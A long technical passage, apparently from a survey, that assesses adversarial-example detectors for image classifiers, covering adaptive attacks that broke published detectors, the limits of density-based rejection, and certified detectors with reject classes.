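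Tramèr argues that it would be surprising to get a robust classifier by adding a search to a ready-made detector, even though robust classifiers can exist (human vision seems to be one). Training data seems to limit robustness more than computation does. In the task with two normally distributed clouds, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness requires more examples however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the failures occur on new ones. The classifier in the theorem can't use its extra computation to train a larger network, because all of that computation happens when it classifies an input. Many of the detectors only apply a standard statistical test to a network's features, and similarly simple ideas have failed to make plain classifiers robust.

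A defender of these detectors can reply that extra computation at test time might make a classifier robust after all. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether it can. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* provides some evidence for the reply. It describes a classifier built from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The classifier first adjusts each input to make it more probable according to the generator, then picks the label that best fits the result. The first step resembles the search in Tramèr's construction, which looks near an altered input for one that the detector accepts. The reported robust accuracy is 75.67%, about as good as that of the best adversarially trained networks.

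Public rankings won't answthis question, because RobustBench generally excludes defences that run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues explain that such loops often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. This rule would also exclude the classifier in Tramèr's theorem.

Training has also improved since 2021 without new real images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with no outside data. That is 4.58 percentage points higher than the previous best model of this kind, which was also trained on generated images, and the improvement came from a better diffusion model. This weakens the argument that data is the limit, but the gain is small compared with the 45 points that Miller's claim would require.

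### Attacks on the detectors themselves

The stronger evidence against these detectors comes from attacks on them. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers, including those of Grosse, Feinman, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows how the designers trained it but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it.

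Six of the ten detectors performed significantly worse than their designers had reported even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which uses the inner layers of a network, caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of clean images.

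Five detectors added no robustness against the attacker who knows everything, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Grosse's detector, for example, gives the network an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the MNIST attacks aimed at the original network. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the network with the extra class, the attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who had to train a substitute network on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time, though with larger perturbations.

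Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial images differ from clean ones in their least important principal components, the directions in which clean images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of MNIST images, where clean pixels are almost always zero and standard attacks change them slightly. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank borders, and they evaded the detector on MNIST by restricting the attack to the more important components.

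The detector that held up best looked fairly robust at first only because the first attack on it was badly designed. Feinman and colleagues ran an image through a network many times, randomly switching off some of its units, and rejected the image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the network and detector as a single combined function, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images because the function varied too much in scale for their optimiser. They then looked for images that many random versions of the network all gave the same wrong label, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this required changes about five times as large as before, but people still couldn't see them.

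Tramèr and colleagues found that this happened often, even though the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The audit includes three of the thirteen defences they circumvented, those by Roth, Li and Yin.

Roth's detector illustrates how tests against fixed attacks mislead. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's scores shift too much towards another label. This catches standard attacks for two reasons. Attacks that maximise error make the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, and noise reduces that confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back.

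An attacker who knows the rule can avoid both problems. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image of another class and altered the input image until the network gave the two nearly the same scores. The detector caught 17% of the altered images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero. Roth and colleagues had reported 71.4% at the same radius.

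A fixed attack generally generates inputs within the radius without taking the detector into account, so a detector can learn to recognise those inputs and still accept other misclassified inputs nearby. Testing the detector on several attacks helps only if the attacks differ in the properties the detector measures.

The audit had found nothing suspicious about Roth's detector, since its claimed 66% was below the 79% that a plain classifier reached at half the radius. A detector can therefore pass the audit and still fail completely. Xu's detector, which compares a network's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it, also failed. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that Sharma and Chen broke it in 2018 with a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner defeated three others, and Tramèr and colleagues another three, so seven of the 14 detectors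 have been broken.

### Would the old claims still look implausible?

Plain classifiers have improved since the audit. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and labelled 93.68% of clean images correctly. Its designers trained it on 300 million generated images but no extra real ones. The best comparable model from early 2021 had a robust accuracy of 64.58%.

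The model with the highest score against AutoAttack (75.28%) ranks second on RobustBench because an attack adapted to one of its components lowered its score to 73.10%. An additional attack lowered another model's score from 71.28% to 64.20%. So even plain classifiers that pass strict standard tests can lose several points to a better attack.

Croce and colleagues list best results of 84.97% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 59.68% on ImageNet at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. The 2019 network from the family the audit used for ImageNet scores 29.22% on the same ImageNet test, so the standard has roughly doubled.

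These rankings use different radii from the audit, but we can still compare them because robust accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. All four claims still imply breakthroughs. Lee's claim implies a plain classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and therefore at least 81% at 8/255, seven points above the current leader. Li's implies 80% at 13/255, which would also be a record. Yin's implies 90% at ℓ2 radius 0.85, while the leader reaches 84.97% at the smaller radius of 0.5. On ImageNet, the claim by Hendrycks and Gimpel implies 76% at 5/255, against a best result of 59.68% at 4/255.

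Miller's and Raghuram's CIFAR-10 claims are for ℓ2 radii of 1.45 and 2 after halving, which are too far from 0.5 for a strict comparison. They are still hard to believe, because the best result at 0.5 without extra real data has risen by less than five points since early 2021, while these claims exceeded the best classifiers of that time by 45 and 46 points.

Other claims no longer stand out. Yu's two-point lead on ImageNet has almost certainly disappeared, and Feinman's seven-point lead on CIFAR-10 may have too. Ma and Liu's ImageNet claim implies 68% at 1/255, which models that get almost 60% at four times that radius seem able to match. Roth's claim of 66% at 8/255 would be unimpressive now even if it were true, because the best classifier without a reject option does better at the same radius.

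### Detectors proposed in 2026

Designers of recent detectors usually test them against an adaptive attack. *GraphRectify* (2026) presents a method for transferring a detector from one network to another, and ends with attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. *Learning to Verify* recommends attacking each detector directly, and warns that a detector can seem robust only because the attack could not optimise through it.

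Earlier failures showed that the details of these attacks matter. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that uses a statistic to compare a set of inputs with clean data. The paper's adaptive attack maximises the classifier's error minus that statistic. Such an attack can keep improving its score by making the classifier more confident in a wrong label, even while the detector still rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues had found this kind of mismatch between an attack's objective and its success in many earlier evaluations. A low success rate for such an attack would therefore be weak evidence of robustness.

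*GeoDetect* (2026) presents a detector for models that process images and text together. The detector measures where an image's features lie relative to those of a batch of other images. In one of the paper's two adaptive tests, the attacker knows the method but optimises against a different batch from the detector's. If that attack fails, it may have overfitted to its own batch. But when Carlini and Wagner attacked a related detector by Feinman and colleagues on MNIST, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew the detector's data.

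*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on images from projected gradient descent and tested on four other attacks, including AutoAttack. The paper also includes an attack that targets the detector, but its main comparison uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC does not give the false-positive and false-negative rates at any one setting, so it can't be used in Tramèr's formula. A detector could have an AUC of 99% and still catch no attacks at settings that reject less than 1% of clean images, if 1% of clean images scored as more suspicious than every adversarial image. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner recommended that papers report at least the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects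 1% of clean images.

When a paper does give those rates, readers can check its CIFAR-10 results against the current rankings. The best plain classifier has 73.71% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, so a detector that scores lower at that radius is no more robust. A detector that scores above 73.71% at 16/255 implies a new record for plain classifiers at 8/255, and its designers should either claim that record or look for a stronger attack.

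## Can a detector reject inputs simply because they look unlike the training data?

Several of the broken detectors rejected inputs that looked too unusual, based on the idea that adversarial images look unlike the training data. This rule catches many attacks that weren't designed to evade it. But it can't catch errors on inputs that look ordinary, and an attacker can exploit its estimate of what is ordinary.

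### The manifold hypothesis

Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like static when displayed as a colour image. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a curved surface, called a manifold, inside the space of all possible images, much as a two-dimensional sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions by one method and about 10 by another.

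*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual argument that attacks push images off the data manifold. Moving an image along the manifold changes what it shows, and eventually its true label. An adversarial perturbation doesn't meaningfully change what the image shows, so it must move the image off the manifold. Training images are scarce there, so the estimated probability density (roughly, how concentrated the data are around a point) should be low. A density-based detector rejects every input whose estimated density is below a threshold.

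A detector that rejects inputs only because they look unlike the training data may miss some adversarial perturbations, since a short step along the data manifold may leave the true label unchanged and the classifier may still misclassify the result.

### How a density rule works

Feinman and colleagues estimated density in feature space, the space of vectors on which a network's final layer decides, because they expected each class to have a simpler shape there than among raw pixels. Their rule handles an input x in three steps:

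1. The network computes the feature vector φ(x) and predicts a label t.
2. The detector compares φ(x) with the feature vectors of all the training images labelled t, the set X_t, and adds up their similarities:

$$\hat K(x,X_t)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\big(-\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

3. If the sum is below the threshold, the detector rejects x. Otherwise it returns t.

A training image adds nearly 1 to the sum if its features are close to those of x, and almost nothing if they are far away compared with the bandwidth σ. If σ is too small, the estimate has gaps between training images, and if σ is too large, the estimate is too smooth to show where the data end.

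If an attack makes the network label a dog "cat", a density detector compares the image with the training images of cats and rejects it if its features are far from all of theirs. This may fail when the altered image lands very near the cats, so Feinman and colleagues combined density with the test that randomly switches off units of the network. Against fixed attacks, the combination had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack lowered the density of only 70% of images, while an iterative attack that continued well past the decision boundary lowered it for 99%. Carlini and Wagner later bypassed the density rule too.

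The other common approach uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images themselves. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of all the actual values gives the likelihood of the whole image. The detector counts how many of the N training images have a likelihood no higher than the new input's. If the count is T, then

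$$p=\frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an input that ranks above only 499 of them gets a p-value of about 1%. A detector that rejects every input at or below that value should reject about 1% of clean images if the model scores new images the same way as its training images, which was nearly true on CIFAR-10.

Song and colleagues found that attacks at radius 8/255 typically lowered an image's likelihood by several orders of magnitude. Random noise of the same size also lowered it, but reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. A low likelihood therefore indicates that an image is unusual, but not necessarily that the classifier is wrong about it.

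### Testing batches of inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave early evidence that attacks change the distribution of inputs. They compared batches of adversarial examples with clean data using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')+k(y,y')-2k(x,y)\big]$$

Here x and x′ are random clean inputs, y and y′ are random inputs from the source under test, and k measures how similar two inputs are. The value is zero if both sources have the same distribution, and it grows as inputs from the same source become more similar to each other than to inputs from the other source.

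The test detected one-step attacks on MNIST in all 200 trials when each batch held 50 adversarial images. Detecting an attack that changed about 20 pixels per image took batches of 100. An attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel went undetected even in batches of 500. Mirroring the digits, a harmless change, also raised the MMD slightly more than a weak one-step attack did.

Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from the training data, because a classifier would otherwise label them correctly. But a difference between whole distributions is little evidence about any single input. For example, the cat photographs that a network mislabels have a different distribution from cat photographs in general, even though each one is an ordinary photograph. Their statistical test can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial,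 so Grosse and colleagues also built the extra-class detector that Carlini and Wagner broke.

Newer batch tests need fewer inputs. *USAD* reports that a modern MMD test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. The paper's own test also compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to random noise. It detected almost every adversarial batch of ten images at radius 4/255. It can still flag a batch of harmless inputs that differ from the reference images, for instance because they come from a new source.

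### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An on-manifold adversarial example is an altered input that stays on the surface of natural data and keeps its true label, but which the classifier gets wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define "keeps its true label" by the data distribution. If p(y | x̃) is the true probability of label y given the altered input x̃, then

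$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

To find such inputs, they needed a manifold they could search. They built one by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. The settings behind each image are therefore known, and any permitted change to the shift, shear, scale or rotation gives another image on the manifold. For real datasets of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold of each class with a generative model, in which an encoder turns an image into a short code and a decoder turns codes back into images. Their attack applies projected gradient descent to the code instead of the pixels, and the decoder turns the altered code into an image. Because the decoder was trained on only one class, the result should still belong to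 that class.

The attack succeeded, though on-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. An ordinary attack adds what looks like random noise, while the on-manifold attack might remove the tail of a handwritten 8.

Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial attacks moved images of letters off the manifold. The point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold. A rule that rejects low-density inputs depends on attacks leaving the manifold in this way.

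Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new clean data. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless they trained the classifier adversarially. If a detector could confine attackers to the manifold, improving a classifier's ordinary accuracy would therefore also make it more robust.

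These experiments limited how much the code could change, not how much the pixels could, so some of the examples may lie outside the usual radius. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) compares distances directly, using attacks on CIFAR-10 that could move only along an approximate manifold or only away from it. The attacks away from the manifold succeeded at much shorter distances than those along it, and at only slightly longer distances than an unrestricted attack. But *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) concludes that on-manifold attacks are also powerful and are neglected in adversarial training.

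### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which the manifold is known exactly. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on.

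"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, then tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. The paper then attacked the network with projected gradient descent, rescaling each point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

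A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close to almost every point. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, n the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

The proof shows that a given amount of error is farthest, on average, from a random point when it forms a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.10, so a typical point is only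 about 0.10 from an error.

Reducing the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the bound on the average distance to the nearest error, from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever errors were common enough to measure, the average distance was close to the bound.

No density threshold can stop this attack, even if the detector estimates the density perfectly. The true density is the same everywhere on a sphere, so an altered point has the same density as the clean point it came from. A threshold that accepts the clean points therefore also accepts every error on the same sphere.

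The result applies to imperfect classifiers, and a rule that measures a point's length solves the task without error. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents another method that yields a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues more generally that a model which captures all the relevant symmetries of the data, such as rotation here, can have adversarial examples only where density is low. Rejecting low-density inputs would therefore be enough to defend such a model.

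Real images also differ from spheres, which extend equally in all directions. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59, while an ordinary network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much greater robustness at the same error rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise finds that real images violate the assumptions behind such theorems, because each class occupies a small region. In its experiments, however, attacks needed a smaller average squared change per pixel as image resolution rose.

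### When the learned density is wrong

A real detector has to learn the density from examples. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that this might help on the spheres. The true density stays the same during the attack, but the learned density could fall where the model is wrong, and the detector would then reject those points. They also proved that this is not guaranteed, even when the model is almost perfect.

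In a numerical example of their construction, inputs have 500 dimensions and two classes, A and B, are equally common. Class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, except for one input in 10,000 that falls inside the ball of radius 1. Class B lies between radius 2 and radius 3, except for one input in 100 million that also falls inside the ball. An input in the ball is therefore almost certainly an A.

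A model might describe B exactly but spread A evenly over the ball of radius 1.1. In 500 dimensions, the ball of radius 1 holds only about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of the larger ball's volume, so the model places almost none of A there and labels the inner ball B. It mislabels only one A input in 10,000. But an attacker can move almost any A input into the inner ball with a change of at most 0.1, which makes the label wrong and raises the input's likelihood under the model.

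Learned densities are often a poor guide to whether an input looks unlike the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model, including PixelCNN, showed the same pattern.

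The points of highest density can be unlike typical data, even in a simple distribution. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly every random draw lies about 55 units away from it. A detector that accepted every high-density input would accept the centre, even though data almost never appear near it.

An attacker who knows the density model can exploit such flaws. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirms that a PixelCNN catches adversarial examples from an attacker who doesn't know about it. But an attack that optimised for both a wrong label and a high likelihood found adversarial images with higher likelihoods than the clean originals, so Song's rule would accept them.

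Fetaya and colleagues tested detectors based on Glow with an attack that starts from a real image of another class, which the detector accepts, and gradually moves towards the target image. The attack always succeeded within an ℓ2 radius of 33/255 on CIFAR-10, but never within 1.5 on MNIST. Blends of two digits look unlike any digit, and the model gave them low likelihoods, which blocked the attack's path. On CIFAR-10, however, the model gave blends of two images higher likelihoods than the real images. A more standard attack, also adapted to the detector, evaded it on at most 6% of CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have suggested a strong defence.

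The label also has little influence on the likelihood of an image. With ten classes, a model can assign a label 99.999% probability if the image is about a million times more likely under that label than under each of the others. Fetaya and colleagues found that the likelihoods of ordinary images vary by far more than this factor. An image paired with the wrong label therefore doesn't have an unusually low likelihood, even when the model classifies the image correctly.

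### What density-based rejection can still gain

Rejecting inputs off the data manifold shrinks the region available to an attacker, potentially by a great deal. Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. This set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 20 or fewer for natural images. Almost any image therefore lies close to inputs that the network would confidently call a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller confident regions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions of far higher dimension than natural images.

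The spheres show how much a perfect surface test could add. A detector that accepts only points of length 1 or 1.3, and labels them by length, withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.3. No plain classifier withstands perturbations of 0.15 on both spheres, because a point of length 1.15 can be 0.15 away from a point on either one. The detector's limit is twice the classifier's, which is Tramèr's factor of two. If the detector keeps the surface test but takes its labels from Gilmer's network, an attacker needs a change of only about 0.18 on average to succeed on the inner sphere. The test still rejects every point off the spheres, but the network's rare errors on them remove most of the gain.

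Recent work has improved the density estimates, mainly by applying them to features instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model's likelihood matches the leading methods for recognising unfamiliar data when the model is trained on features from a pretrained network. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proved that likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. That condition does not hold for an attacker, who picks the points where the score is wrong. Both papers concern unfamiliar data, so their results do not show that the detectors withstand an adaptive attack.

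Evidence on attacks is less encouraging. Some detectors use a diffusion model to estimate the slope of the log-density at each noise level, and treat that slope as a sign that an input has left the data manifold. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that the slope at a single noise level can't fully separate adversarial inputs from natural ones because it depends too heavily on which level is chosen. *USAD* describes an earlier diffusion-based detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models.

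Detectors of AI-generated images have the same problem. They often pass an image through a generative model and measure how well the model reconstructs it, which roughly tests how far the image is from the model's own manifold. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) shows that an attacker who knows the detector can optimise through the reconstruction and the decision together, and finds these detectors highly vulnerable. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the reconstruction models are usually public, so real attackers can often learn what they need for such an attack.

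## Do certified detectors cover larger perturbations than certified classifiers?

On CIFAR-10, certified detectors cover about twice the radius of certified plain classifiers at about the same certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of clean inputs for which a proof rules out every error within the radius. This result agrees with the factor of two in Tramèr's theorems. No new attack can break a correct proof, so these detectors can't fail the way earlier ones did. But their certified accuracy is low, below 43% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and the larger radius lowers clean accuracy.

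### Interval bounds through a small network

A network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A certificate therefore has to show that the true class keeps the highest score at every point within the radius. An exact check is too slow for large networks, so faster methods compute a lower bound on the true class's lead over the others and certify the input if that bound is above zero. The bound may be lower than the actual lead.

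The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose each value entering a layer lies within some distance of a centre, and write c for the list of centres and r for the list of distances. If the layer has weights W and biases b, the values leaving it lie within r′ of c′, where

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

and |W| is W without its minus signs. Most networks of this kind then apply a step called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each range. The ranges take only two passes through the network, according to Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*.

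A toy network with two inputs, a and b, shows the arithmetic. Its hidden layer computes h₁ = a − b and h₂ = a + b, followed by ReLU. The score for "cat" is h₁ + h₂ and the score for "dog" is 2 − h₁ − h₂. The clean input is a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, which gives cat a score of 1.2 and dog a score of 0.8. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04, IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The inputs lie between 0.56 and 0.64 and between 0.36 and 0.44.
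2. Each hidden value can move by 0.08, so h₁ lies between 0.12 and 0.28, and h₂ between 0.92 and 1.08.
3. Cat's lead over dog is 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2, which lies between 0.08 and 0.72. It is always positive, so IBP certifies the input.

At radius 0.06, the same steps put the lead between −0.08 and 0.88, so the certificate fails even though the input is safe. As long as a is larger than b, h₁ + h₂ equals 2a, so cat stays ahead until a falls to 0.5, at radius 0.1. IBP's bound is looser because it combines the lowest values of h₁ and h₂, although one requires a high b and the other a low b. It certifies this input only up to radius 0.05, half the true limit.

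This slack builds up from layer to layer, so IBP usually proves little about a network that was not trained for certification. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the network's worst loss within the radius. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are hard to certify, while training on the bounds alone lowers clean accuracy. The best current methods combine the two. They still use IBP, because tighter bounds make the training problem less smooth and generally produce worse networks.

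### Adding a reject class

With a third score, for ⊥, fixed at 1.1, the toy network answers "cat" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.1, "dog" when it is below 0.9, and ⊥ in between. At each point within the radius, a certificate now only has to show that cat or ⊥ scores higher than dog, rather than cat specifically.

The lead of ⊥ over dog is h₁ + h₂ − 0.9. At radius 0.06, IBP gives a lower bound of 0.06 on this lead, so the certificate that failed before now succeeds. The largest radius that IBP can certify rises from 0.05 to 0.075, and the true limit rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Raising the score for ⊥ to just below 1.2 brings these limits close to 0.1 and 0.2, twice their original values. If the score were any higher, the network would reject the clean input.

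In larger networks, the true class may beat a wrong class k at some points and ⊥ may beat it at others, though neither does so everywhere. A verifier can handle this case by averaging. Write s for the scores, y for the true class and η for any weight between 0 and 1. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, so

$$\max(s_y-s_k,\;s_\bot-s_k)\ \ge\ \eta\,(s_y-s_k)+(1-\eta)(s_\bot-s_k)$$

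If a single η makes the right-hand side positive throughout the ranges, the network can't return k. For example, suppose the two leads are t and 0.2 − t, where t is a hidden value between −0.1 and 0.3. Each lead can be negative, but their average is always 0.1.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained networks for this condition. Their objective has three terms:

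$$L=L_{\text{robust}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{robust-abstain}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term is the worst loss within the radius when only the true label is acceptable. The second is the worst loss when ⊥ is also acceptable, so it uses the smaller of the losses for the true label and ⊥ at each perturbed point. The third is the ordinary loss on clean inputs, which discourages the network from rejecting them. Nobody can compute the first two terms exactly, so training uses IBP's upper bounds on them. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

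### Several reject classes

A single reject score may be too simple to separate clean inputs from every kind of attack. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with clean data centred on 0 and attacks centred on −10 and 10. A detector that compares two linear scores can reject only the inputs on one side of a cutoff, so it either misses about half of the attacks or rejects nearly everything. A detector with two reject classes can reject values below −5 and above 5, which removes almost all errors.

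A network with several reject classes can be turned into an equivalent network with one by adding a layer that takes the highest of the reject scores. But the extra layer loosens the bounds computed by interval bound propagation (IBP). In a toy test with 400 points, IBP failed to certify 13 points for a network with two reject classes and 21 for the equivalent deeper network.

Adding reject classes doesn't always help, because the trained network may assign nearly all adversarial examples to a few of them. A shallow CIFAR-10 network with ten reject classes did worse than one with a single reject class. Baharlouei and colleagues corrected this by adding a penalty for leaving reject classes unused. Their accuracies for deeper CIFAR-10 networks appear below. IBP-CROWN combines IBP with tighter linear bounds, and β-CROWN is a slower verifier that splits the problem into cases.

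| ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Plain, IBP | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| 8/255 | Plain, IBP-CROWN | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | One reject class | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| 8/255 | Several reject classes, IBP | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | Several reject classes, β-CROWN | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| 16/255 | Plain, IBP | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| 16/255 | Plain, IBP-CROWN | 33.9% | 23.2% |
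| 16/255 | One reject class | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | Several reject classes, IBP | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| 16/255 | Several reject classes, β-CROWN | 33.8% | 37.2% |

The figures in the last two rows exceed the network's clean accuracy, so they can't be certified accuracies in the sense used here, which counts false rejections as errors. The verification condition only rules out wrong labels, so a clean image that the network rejects can satisfy it. In the last row, at least 3.4% of clean images must be both rejected and verified. The figures for networks with reject classes are therefore upper limits on certified accuracy, and the true values for the last two rows are at most 33.8%.

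The better verifier also accounts for much of the improvement over a single reject class. With IBP certificates, the extra reject classes add 2.2 percentage points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255. Switching to β-CROWN on the same networks adds another 3.9 points at 8/255 and 1.8 at 16/255.

A reject class still appears to help at a fixed radius. At 16/255, a model with one reject class has a verified accuracy of 32.1%, compared with 23.2% for the IBP-CROWN classifier, and almost the same clean accuracy. At 8/255, verified accuracy is only 3.3 points higher, and clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower.

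### Rejecting whatever cannot be certified

A certified plain classifier can become a detector without retraining. It runs its certifier on each input before answering and returns ⊥ if the certificate fails. Wong and Kolter used this idea in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). The method is guaranteed to flag every adversarial example within the radius, though it may also flag some clean inputs.

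Suppose an attacker moves a correctly labelled clean input by at most ε and this changes the classifier's label. The clean input is then within ε of the altered one but has a different label, so no correct certifier can certify the altered input at radius ε.

Running the certifier at radius ε/2 is enough to protect clean inputs that the detector accepts against changes of up to ε. This is a practical version of Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction that replaces the exhaustive search with a certifier. An imprecise certifier may reject more inputs than the search would, but it can't accept an input that the search would reject.

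Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the rejection rule into the network as an extra class. Their method needs a number Kᵢ for each class i, which limits how much the class's score can change per unit of distance. If j is the class with the highest score, the score for ⊥ is

$$s_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\big[s_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\epsilon/2\big]$$

The score for ⊥ is the strongest rival's score plus the most that the gap between the leader and that rival could shrink over a distance of ε/2. Suppose the leader scores 3, the rival scores 1, and both constants are 1. If ε/2 is 0.8, the score for ⊥ is 2.6, which is below 3, so the network accepts the input. If ε/2 is 1.2, the score for ⊥ is 3.4, which is above 3, so the network rejects it.

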